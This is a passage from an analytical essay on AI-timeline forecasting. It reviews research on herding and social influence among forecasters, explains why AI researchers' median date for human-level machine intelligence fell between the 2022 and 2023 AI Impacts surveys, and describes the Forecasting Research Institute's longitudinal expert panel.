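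People who look at the page may differ from people who don't, for instance by knowing less about the company. So in 2015 Estimize let Da and Huang hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people for randomly chosen companies. They paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. Individual sighted forecasts were again slightly more accurate, by about 0.2 cents, and 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the sighted ones in 62 of 103 announcements. That would happen at least that often by chance only about 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real but not large.

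In a pilot covering 13 companies, the blind users could revise their forecasts after seeing everyone else's. The average of their first forecasts was more accurate than the average of their revised forecasts for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But the differences were small, adding up to about 3.2 cents per share across the ten companies and about the same across the two.

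Estimize found the results convincing enough that it began hiding other people's forecasts from all users in November 2015. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the change and 64% of the time over the next year. This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, and the gain was smaller and not statistically significant for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

Da and Huang also ranked users' influence by how often others viewed them, using the algorithm Google invented to rank web pages. Users relied more on public information when it included forecasts from influential users, who were no more accurate than anyone else. When an influential user forecast above the consensus, the final consensus tended to rise.

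### When influence helps a crowd

Other experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether social influence makes a crowd less accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or neither, depending on the question. They could not talk to each other.

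Students who saw one another's answers converged, but their groups' errors did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider relying on that range was more likely to be misled. The students still grew more confident. Experts who have converged on a date could likewise feel surer without having learned anything.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, however, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that social influence made a group's estimates more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, and less accurate in centralised ones, where some people had much more. They randomly assigned participants to one of these networks or to a control group, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in food.

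If all forecasters move the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, the average does not change. It can become more accurate only if the least accurate forecasters move a larger fraction than the others. That can happen when people who know little are more willing to change their minds. In a centralised network, everyone moves towards a prominent person's forecast, whether or not it is accurate.

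*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) models people who start with independent noisy estimates and then repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, without considering where those opinions came from. In a well-connected network, everyone ends up with the same weighted average of the starting estimates. If a hundred people have equal weight, the typical error of that average is a tenth of one person's. If one of them has half the weight, it rises to about half of one person's.

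Centralisation can't explain Lorenz and colleagues' results, though, because everyone in their groups had equal influence. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Lorenz and colleagues objected that their groups lost diversity without a real gain in accuracy. But they mention in a footnote that the groups' errors did fall slightly, as Becker and colleagues would expect when influence is equal.

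The starting estimates also matter. The true number of murders was 198. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the ordinary average of first answers was 838, while the geometric mean, which is closer to a typical answer, was 174. Students who saw the ordinary average revised upwards, which happened to be towards the truth. If the typical answer had started above the truth, the same upward revision would have made it less accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on the network and the starting estimates together.

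AI timelines are more like the murder question than company earnings, because a few people give dates centuries away. Showing forecasters the group's mean date would therefore pull them toward a much later date than showing them the median. The field also looks fairly centralised, since many forecasters read the same few people.

### Forecasts that are too similar and too wide

These studies used single numbers, but AI forecasters often give probabilities for a range of dates. In a model by Satopää, Jia and Keppo, in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, each expert has some public information that everyone shares and some private information. Each reports a bell curve, described by a mean and a variance, and tries both to be accurate and to stay close to the other experts' curves. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the share of effort that goes into staying close. Let x be the date the private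 information points to and y the date the public information points to, with precisions τₓ and τᵧ (one divided by the variance). The expert then reports the mean

μ = [(1 − r)τₓx + τᵧy] / [(1 − r)τₓ + τᵧ]

When r is 0, this is the rational forecast. As r rises, forecasters give less weight to their private information, and when r is 1 they all report the public date.

Suppose public evidence points to AGI in 2050 and a forecaster's own evidence points to 2030, each with a standard deviation of ten years. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy reports a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 7.1 years. One who puts half their effort into matching other people's forecasts reports a mean of 2043 and a standard deviation of 9.2 years. The herding forecaster's distribution is wider because a narrow one centered on a different year would overlap less with other people's.

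Honest forecasters with weak private evidence also produce similar, wide curves, so that pattern alone doesn't show herding. In this model, herding forecasters far from the public view report wider curves than those near it, whereas honest forecasters' curves are all equally wide. With means and variances from enough people, researchers can use the model to estimate r before anyone knows the outcome, although for a single event two sets of values fit equally well, and with means alone infinitely many do.

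*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* applies this model to surveys of economic forecasters by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and estimates that experts put about 19% of their effort into making their forecasts similar to others'. A related model in *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* (Keppo and Satopää, 2024) gives 37% for forecasters of share prices. In both cases herding fell sharply during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and then rose again. It was also lower for forecasts four or five years ahead, which might suggest less herding over distant AGI dates, though economists don't debate long-range GDP forecasts the way people debate AGI.

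When Satopää and colleagues tested the herding model on forecasts they had left out, it beat a version without herding on only 45% of the 471 European forecasting tasks, although the average likelihood ratio still favoured herding.

### The standard test and what can fool it

The usual test for herding in single-number forecasts comes from Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, and it uses outcomes. An honest forecast should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the consensus is. Suppose a forecaster privately expects 110 when the consensus is 100, and publishes 105 to be safe. The published number is still above the consensus, but it will exceed the outcome less than half the time. A forecaster who exaggerates and publishes 115 will exceed the outcome more than half the time. The test measures this rate, does the same for forecasts below the consensus,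 and averages the two:

S = ½ [P(forecast > outcome, given forecast > consensus) + P(forecast < outcome, given forecast < consensus)]

A value of 0.5 means no bias, a lower value means herding, and a higher value means anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences from the crowd. Averaging the two rates protects the test against shocks that affect everyone. If a boom makes outcomes higher than anyone expected, the first rate falls and the second rises, so the average changes less.

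Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts anti-herd, meaning that they place their forecasts further from the consensus than their own information warrants. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) found the same among forecasters of house building, using more than 20,000 forecasts, in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*. Their S statistic, which is above 0.5 when forecasters anti-herd, was 0.60 in the United States, 0.58 in Canada and 0.65 in Japan for forecasts of the current year. In the United States and Canada, the forecasters who anti-herded most were the least accurate.

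Forecasters can still earn more by giving different answers from one another. Pierdzioch and colleagues describe a model in which some customers buy from the forecaster with the best long-run record, while others buy from whoever was right last time. Suppose twenty forecasters choose the most likely value, which has a 30% chance of being right. Because they would share the second group's spending, each can expect 1.5% of it. A lone forecaster who picks a value with a 5% chance can expect 5%. Someone who makes a living from public attention might choose an extreme AGI date for the same reason.

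Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found evidence of herding rather than scattering among stock analysts. Share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. They take this as a sign that investors know analysts herd and discount their agreement.

*Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists twenty earlier studies of economic and business forecasters. About half found anti-herding and about a third found herding. Clements argues many such findings may come from noise, meaning any difference between forecasters that doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

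Suppose forecasters ignore one another and all expect 2% inflation, except one whose faulty model produces 3%. By the next survey the fault has gone and that forecaster reports 2%. A common test checks whether people who were above the last consensus then revise downwards, and it would count this forecaster as herding. Bernhardt and colleagues' test would count the same forecaster as anti-herding, because the 3% forecast was above the consensus and probably above the outcome too.

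Clements found this contradiction in American survey data from 1981 to 2013. About 60% of inflation forecasters seemed to herd on the revision test, while about half seemed to anti-herd on a version of the Bernhardt test. A third test, which is robust to noise, showed little of either. Clements concludes that the forecasters probably did little herding or anti-herding, and that noise or incomplete information explains the first two results. The same problem weakens the evidence for anti-herding among analysts and housing forecasters.

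### Looking for herding in AI forecasts

Some of these signs are visible now, while others depend on outcomes that nobody knows yet.

| Possible sign of herding | Needs the outcome? | What else could explain or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters revise towards the last published consensus | No | Random errors that disappear by the next survey |
| Forecasters far from the crowd report wider curves | No | Later dates naturally come with wider ranges |
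| Forecasts move towards an influential person's new date | No | Everyone read the same news |
| People who see the consensus give less varied answers than people who don't | No | Sensible deference |
| Forecasts above the consensus exceed the outcome less than half the time | Yes | Noise pushes the result the other way |
| The consensus is less accurate when people have seen it | Yes | People who choose to look may know less |

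The Bernhardt test couldn't detect herding in a single survey of AGI dates, even after AGI arrived. If AGI arrives later than the survey's consensus date, every forecast earlier than the consensus is also earlier than the outcome, so one of the two rates is 100% and S can't be below 0.5. If AGI arrives earlier than the consensus date, the other rate is 100%. The same limit applies to any single survey about a single event, however much herding there was. The test could work on nearer-term questions with many separate answers, such as scores on AI benchmarks, but forecasters may herd less on those than on a famous date.

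The Estimize experiment would be easier to repeat. A survey could ask a random half of its respondents for an AGI date before showing them the current median, and the other half afterwards. The difference in spread between the two groups would measure how much respondents rely on the median, without having to wait for AGI. Respondents may rely on it very little. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters barely converged after months of trying to persuade each other about the risks from AI.

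## Why did AI researchers' median date fall by 13 years between 2022 and 2023?

AI researchers' median date for HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in summer 2022 and 2047 in October 2023. AI Impacts ran all three surveys with nearly the same questions and published the anonymised answers, so anyone can test the likely explanations against the data.

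### The three surveys

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited recent authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2022 survey, the organisers split the 2021 authors at random between their own survey and another team's (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). They contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 replies (17%). For 2023, they added three more conferences and a journal, reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies (15%) (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The 2023 invitation offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk.

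Separate random groups answered the HLMI question and the question about FAOL, the full automation of labor. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the FAOL question only after estimating when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

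| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI median is the only one of the four dates that did not move later between 2016 and 2022. All four moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the 10% dates in 2023 were still slightly later than in 2016. (For the 2016 FAOL median, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table.)

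### The size of the change

The probabilities of HLMI and FAOL rose by about the same amount, although the median date fell by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL. The group's probability of HLMI by 2047 rose from about a third in 2022 to a half in 2023. Its probability of FAOL by 2116 also rose to a half, from roughly a third if we draw a straight line through the 2022 dates. The FAOL date moved further because its probability curve is flatter.

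Raising the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 from a third to a half doubles the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1. A rational person would make that revision after seeing evidence twice as likely if HLMI were coming by then as if it were not. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 could easily have been evidence that strong, so hype isn't needed to explain a fall of this size, though it could still have caused it.

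Adamczewski found that opinion about FAOL in 2023 was extremely polarised, with one large cluster of respondents giving almost no chance of it by 2100 and another considering it almost certain. If opinion was similarly split in 2022, the 17-point rise in the average could have come from about one respondent in six moving from the first cluster to the second while everyone else's forecasts stayed the same. It could also have come from everyone becoming slightly more confident.

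### Did different people answer?

The surveys questioned different people each time, so a change in the mix of respondents could explain the fall, but several possible changes of this kind had effects that were too small. The shift that such a change can cause is roughly the change in a subgroup's share of respondents times the gap between that subgroup's forecasts and everyone else's.

The four venues added in 2023 could explain only a small part of the fall. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' HLMI medians differed by about three months, and their dates for most of the narrower tasks by less than half a year, but their FAOL medians differed by 6.3 years. About 42% of those who opened the survey came only from the new venues, so adding them could account for two or three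 years of the 48-year fall in the FAOL median and almost none of the fall in the HLMI median.

Region matters more. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, and they made up about 39% of those whose region Grace and colleagues report. Even if the 2022 sample had included no such respondents, adding them would have moved the median by only about four years (39% of 11). The 2022 sample did include some, since Grace and colleagues found the same regional difference in all three surveys. Time in the field and number of citations made no significant difference to respondents' HLMI dates.

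The 2022 survey had also received a lot of press coverage, which could have drawn more people with a special interest in AI timelines into the 2023 survey. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if nobody like this had answered in 2022, and all of them in 2023 were certain of HLMI by 2047 while everyone else still gave it a one-in-three chance, the group's probability for 2047 would have risen by five percentage points, less than a third of the actual rise.

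Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, but this could explain the fall only if the overrepresentation grew a great deal in fourteen months. Grace and colleagues found that some groups were less likely to reply in 2023. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among a sample of non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Nobody has published the same comparison for 2022, so a change in who declined could still explain the fall, but only if it involved a trait that strongly affects timelines and that none of these checks picked up.

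### Did the questions cause the fall?

The format of the HLMI question affected forecasts more than the fourteen months between the surveys did. In 2023, the fitted medians for the two formats were 17 and 34 years, and the raw answers that Adamczewski reports also differ by a factor of two. The typical respondent asked for years at fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the typical respondent asked for probabilities at fixed years put it 40 years away.

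The way an analyst combines the answers also matters. By pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers and taking the median respondent's probability in each year instead of the average, Adamczewski arrived at a combined median date of 2073 for 2023. That is 26 years later than the usual headline, and it comes from the same answers. (Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is a better method than the average, but recommends the pooling with moderate confidence.)

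The year 2047 is partly a product of the method. The fall is harder to dismiss, because AI Impacts used the same method both times, and an error that shifts both surveys' dates equally doesn't change the difference between them. Grace and colleagues also tested the fall using only respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, with a test that ignores the most extreme answers. These respondents put HLMI 12.5 years closer in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. This test doesn't depend on fitted curves or on how many people received each format. The later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is still shorter than the 37 years that all the 2022 respondents gave on average.

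A change in how AI Impacts handled answers of "never" cannot explain the fall, because it could only have made the 2023 dates later. In 2022 the analysts replaced these answers with the latest year that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they replaced them with 100 million years.

FAOL is a less stable measure. Its median was 75 years later than the HLMI median in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Because the gap between two such similar questions shrank by 35 years in fourteen months, we can learn little from the 48-year fall in the FAOL date beyond its direction.

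### Did forecasts move where AI had improved?

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and 11 moved later, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier.

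Forecasts moved 13 years earlier for HLMI but only one year earlier for tasks, partly because most of the tasks were already quite close. The HLMI median was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, a reduction of 37%. If researchers had cut every forecast by the same proportion, a task eight years away in 2022 would have been five years away in 2023, which is two years earlier on the calendar. The actual shift for tasks was one year, so by this rough estimate researchers revised the tasks about half as much as HLMI.

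If new evidence drove the revision, forecasts should have moved most for the tasks that the new systems did well. Grace and colleagues published a separate test for each task, again using only the people who gave years for fixed probabilities. The table shows how many years closer each task was forecast to be in 2023 than in 2022. A task whose forecast calendar date had not changed would be about 1.2 years closer because of the time between the surveys.

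| Task | Years closer in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Write fiction good enough for the bestseller list | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a robot body | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Write simple Python code from a description | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |
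| Win the World Series of Poker | 1.0 | −1.4 to 3.5 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video | −0.5 | −1.8 to 0.9 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

The pattern is roughly what one would expect from people who had spent a year using chatbots. Nine of the 32 tasks mainly involve language or code: translating text, translating a newly discovered language, phone banking, three kinds of question answering, school essays, bestselling fiction and simple Python. These came an average of 2.8 years closer. The seven game-playing tasks came only 0.8 years closer, less than the year between surveys, so their forecast dates moved slightly later. General excitement should have brought the dates for games and laundry forward too.

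This evidence is only suggestive. Most of the intervals are wide, and forecasts for only seven of the 32 tasks moved by a statistically significant amount. All seven moved closer, whereas chance alone would produce one or two significant results, in either direction. One of the seven is the robot race, a task on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little bearing.

Forecasts for individual occupations also shifted unevenly. Researchers moved the automation of their own job about 22 years closer, while their forecast for truck drivers stayed the same number of years away. Researchers know their own job best, and much of it is writing code and text. But 22 years is a very large revision, and the interval runs from 9 to 35 years.

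Researchers may have had good reason to revise their HLMI forecasts more than their forecasts for individual tasks. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were striking for how many different things one system could do, and that breadth is more relevant to a question about every task than to a question about StarCraft. Alternatively, the prevailing mood may affect HLMI forecasts more, because a question about all human work gives researchers nothing concrete to check their answers against. Both explanations predict a larger revision for HLMI, so that pattern doesn't distinguish between them.

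### Were researchers catching up with old news?

Some of what impressed researchers in 2023 existed before the 2022 survey. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that had finished training in early 2022, and similar models had been available to developers for some time. GitHub's Copilot had been writing short Python functions since 2021. An AI researcher could have known all this in June 2022. Those who did would have learned less from ChatGPT's launch than the public did, though GPT-4 was a real advance.

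AI Impacts kept every task from its 2016 survey, even those AI had since accomplished, so the later surveys should show whether researchers had overlooked past achievements. By 2022 AI had beaten top professionals at six-player poker and passed the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 Atari games. Yet the combined forecasts in 2022 and 2023 still placed AI's success at poker and Atari in the future.

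The method limits how useful this test is. The gamma curves that AI Impacts fitted start at the date of the survey, so they can never put a median in the past. People who gave probabilities for fixed years were asked about ten years at the shortest. Someone who thought AI could already win at poker would answer 100% for ten years, as would someone who was sure it would happen in five. A combined forecast of a few years may therefore include answers from many people who thought AI could already do the task.

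Changes between the surveys are more informative than the dates themselves. Forecasts for poker and Atari did not move noticeably earlier, and nothing important had happened in either. The forecast for Python coding came 2.5 years closer even though Copilot already existed at the time of the 2022 survey, which is what one would expect if researchers took the ability seriously only once everyone around them was using it. However, the interval for that change includes zero, so it is weak evidence.

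The survey's other answers are a better guide to whether a change of mood spread through the field. If researchers had accepted the warnings in the two open letters of 2023 along with shorter timelines, they should have become more worried. But the share giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%. The share who thought people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023.

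So the warnings probably did not change researchers' timelines, at least not by persuading them of the danger. Researchers could still have been influenced by the widespread feeling that AI was speeding up. The share who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there rose only from 56% to 60%, a small change beside a 13-year fall. This suggests that most of the revision came from something other than what researchers saw in their own specialities.

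### Why did nothing happen between 2016 and 2022?

The six years before 2022 included GPT-3, the first language model that could do many tasks from a few examples, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins very accurately. If fourteen months of progress justified a 13-year revision, it is odd that these six years led to a revision of only one year.

Part of the answer is that comparing calendar dates misses some of the change in forecasts. In its first report on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the forecast for HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37. But a rational forecaster's median date should move later when years pass without the event. The 2016 curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, which implies about 7% by 2022 and 49% by 2060. Someone who held that forecast and learned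 only that HLMI had not arrived by 2022 should have lowered the chance by 2060 to about 45% and moved the median to about 2064.

The 2022 respondents instead gave a 50% chance by 2060. Moving from 45% to 50% requires evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. By the same method, the revision between 2022 and 2023 required a ratio of about 2. So the group treated six years of progress as much weaker evidence than the following fourteen months.

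Perhaps progress up to 2022 went much as researchers had expected, in which case it should not have changed their forecasts. Some survey answers support this. The share who said progress in their area had been speeding up fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across all three surveys, 15 had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. This could mean that AI progressed more slowly than the 2016 group expected. It could also be because near-term forecasts often slip, a problem made worse here by a method that cannot record a task as already done.

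Chance may also have hidden a real change of several years, in either direction, between 2016 and 2022. The 2016 survey had only 259 answers on HLMI, and even with more answers, the uncertainty interval for the change between 2022 and 2023 was ten years wide.

The third explanation is that most researchers were not paying attention to the question. In Adamczewski's figures, typical answers were round numbers, with 5, 20 and 50 years given for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Someone used to saying "20 years" can ignore a lot of gradual progress, then change their answer when a striking product makes the question feel urgent. On this view, part of the 2023 revision was overdue. Between 2016 and 2023 the median moved 14 years earlier, an average of two years per year, which looks much less like a panic.

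Inattention probably contributed, because it is otherwise hard to explain why the median date barely moved before 2022 and then fell so far. If so, new systems gave researchers some fresh evidence and also made them notice evidence they already had. A forecaster who reacts late in this way can still arrive at a reasonable date, even though the change will seem at the time to have been made for the wrong reason.

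### What a fourth survey could settle

The answers don't show whether the median fell in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, or the following summer, so the survey data aren't enough to attribute the fall to any one event.

Another survey would help show whether researchers had overreacted to ChatGPT or were catching up with evidence they had neglected. Overreaction should have been followed by dates moving later again as the novelty faded, whereas catching up should have left them steady until something new surprised researchers. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but its blog listed none in January 2026. Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 figure in April 2026. A survey taken after AI agents became widely used might well give a different date, and until one is published, 2047 should be read as researchers' opinion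 in 2023.

Even a long series of such surveys would not show how many people changed their minds. A group's median can fall by 13 years because most members revised their forecasts modestly or because a minority revised theirs drastically, and the two cases need different explanations. To start finding out which happened, AI Impacts also wrote in 2022 to everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar 2019 survey by other researchers, to form a matched panel.

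## Do the same experts change their answers when asked again?

Asking the same experts the same question twice shows how many of them changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It is the first panel to do this with AI experts on a regular schedule, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

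### How the panel works

The institute plans to continue its monthly surveys for at least three years. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It also asked invitees to suggest two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

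The experts who replied differed somewhat from those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who replied. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed.

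Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes use scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. On a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes 30% and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If the same person says 50% to be closer to colleagues, the expected penalty rises to 0.25. Herding therefore lowers a forecaster's expected winnings, though not by much, and on a question about 2040 the loss comes years later. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few can tempt forecasters to give forecasts more extreme than their beliefs.

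Panelists answer alone, without discussion. But the institute publishes the results of each survey, so panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's before they answer a question again. Panelists also receive the same background data with each question, which Murphy and colleagues concede could make their forecasts less independent.

Because some panelists drop out, a matched comparison describes only those who stayed. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys and by 4% between the second and third.

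### What changed in nine months

In summer 2025 the institute asked how much impact AI would have on human society by 2040, and repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 would make AI comparable to the rise of humans. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 7.9.

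The Forecasting Research Institute compared the first and second answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times, and did the same for the public.

| | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 participants, 74% ended within one point of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a point. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five.

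The rise in the average is harder to explain by chance. A quarter of people moved by more than a point, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the changes roughly followed a bell curve. At least 200 of the 264 people were experts, since the panel has only 60 superforecasters. The standard error of an average over 200 people would then be about 0.06, and the experts' average rose by three times that. Most of the rise probably came from small increases, because the big risers and big fallers would together have added only 0.06 to the group's average if each had moved by 1.5 points.

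The panel expected more from AI than it had nine months earlier, but many individual changes cancelled each other out. Some of these changes are presumably noise, since few people could reproduce the probabilities they gave nine months before even if their views had not changed. Others may reflect real disagreement about how to interpret the evidence from those nine months.

The institute also reports which level each person thought most likely. Among experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%. A person who gives 34% to one level and 33% to the next can switch between them by moving one percentage point, so these shares can suggest a bigger change than the averages do.

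On average, experts gave a 63% chance in 2025 that AI would be at least a technology of the century, and 70% in 2026. These figures cover everyone who answered each survey, so the two groups are not strictly matched. To justify that increase in the odds, new evidence would need to be about 1.4 times as likely if AI is going to be that important as if it isn't. The equivalent figure was about 2 when AI researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

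### Did they copy one another?

The superforecasters started 0.36 points below the experts and finished 0.17 below, so the gap roughly halved. They had the chance to defer to the experts, because the institute published the experts' first answers in November 2025. But both groups' forecasts rose, and if the groups had only been copying each other, the experts' forecasts should have fallen. Something from outside the panel must have moved at least one group.

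New evidence is an obvious possible explanation. The panel had reason to think its expectations were too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model passed the median expert's forecast for a coding test in 2026 almost as soon as the survey closed. If the superforecasters expected less from AI at first, the same results should have surprised them more, which would also explain why they changed their forecasts more.

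The other possible explanation is a change of mood among people who follow AI, set off by a few influential writers whom both experts and superforecasters read. The panel can't rule that out, but it is evidence against the simpler explanation that hype caused the revisions. Company announcements and newspaper coverage also reach the general public, which barely changed its forecasts. The public may just pay less attention to AI. In that case, revising went with attention to AI, and people who pay attention see the evidence as well as the hype.

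### Why the panel looks steadier than famous forecasters

Over the same nine months, several prominent individuals moved their AGI dates later and then earlier again. By comparison, a rise of 0.20 on a ten-point scale looks small. Part of the contrast is real, because averages vary less than individual forecasts, and part comes from how the institute measured.

With two surveys nine months apart, a panelist who became sceptical in the autumn and changed back by the spring would appear not to have moved. The question is also less sensitive to changes of view than one asking for a date. A forecaster who moves AGI from 2031 to 2028 has made a large revision, but either date leaves AI about a decade to change the world before 2040, so their expected level of impact might hardly change.

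The one-point band is also generous. Nearly all the group averages lie between 7 and 8, and someone who shifted all their probability from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" would have moved exactly one point. The 74% who stayed within the band therefore include people who changed their minds quite a lot.

Selection also affects which public forecasts get noticed. Forecasters become well known partly by publishing revisions, and a post saying that its author's forecast hasn't changed since June won't be shared widely. A panel records the people who didn't change their forecasts, who may be common among prominent forecasters too.

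The panel's only evidence so far about experts changing their minds comes from this one question. The next survey closed on June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report on that survey, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions but does not include a second matched comparison. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat their recurring questions once a year. One they singled out was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In 2025, the median expert gave this a 60% chance.

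### Forecasting what colleagues will say

The panel's AGI forecasts come from a single survey, so they can't show a change yet. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. Any later change will be hard to interpret because the question was about the panelists' agreement rather than when AGI would exist.

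The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening. If it does happen, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes before 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. The experts' unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is about 2057 by linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because it treats the medians as if they all came from one person.

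The institute has a good reason for asking in this way, since a majority vote of a known panel is at least a clear rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. But the rule rewards panelists for predicting their colleagues. Suppose a panelist expects a system that meets the definition in 2040 and thinks the majority will take five years to admit it. The panelist should answer 2045. If the panelist later decides that the majority will agree immediately, the answer moves to 2040, although nothing about AI has changed.

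The same rule makes evidence and contagion harder to tell apart. On an ordinary question, a panelist who reads the others' forecasts has to decide how much weight to give their views on AI. Under this rule, the others' opinions are part of what the panelist has to forecast, so a good forecaster would pay close attention to them.

The definition is also in some doubt. The main text of the institute's post sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote sets a higher one, requiring an AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A repeat of the question would have to use the same definition as the original.

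### The dispute over the 2030 question

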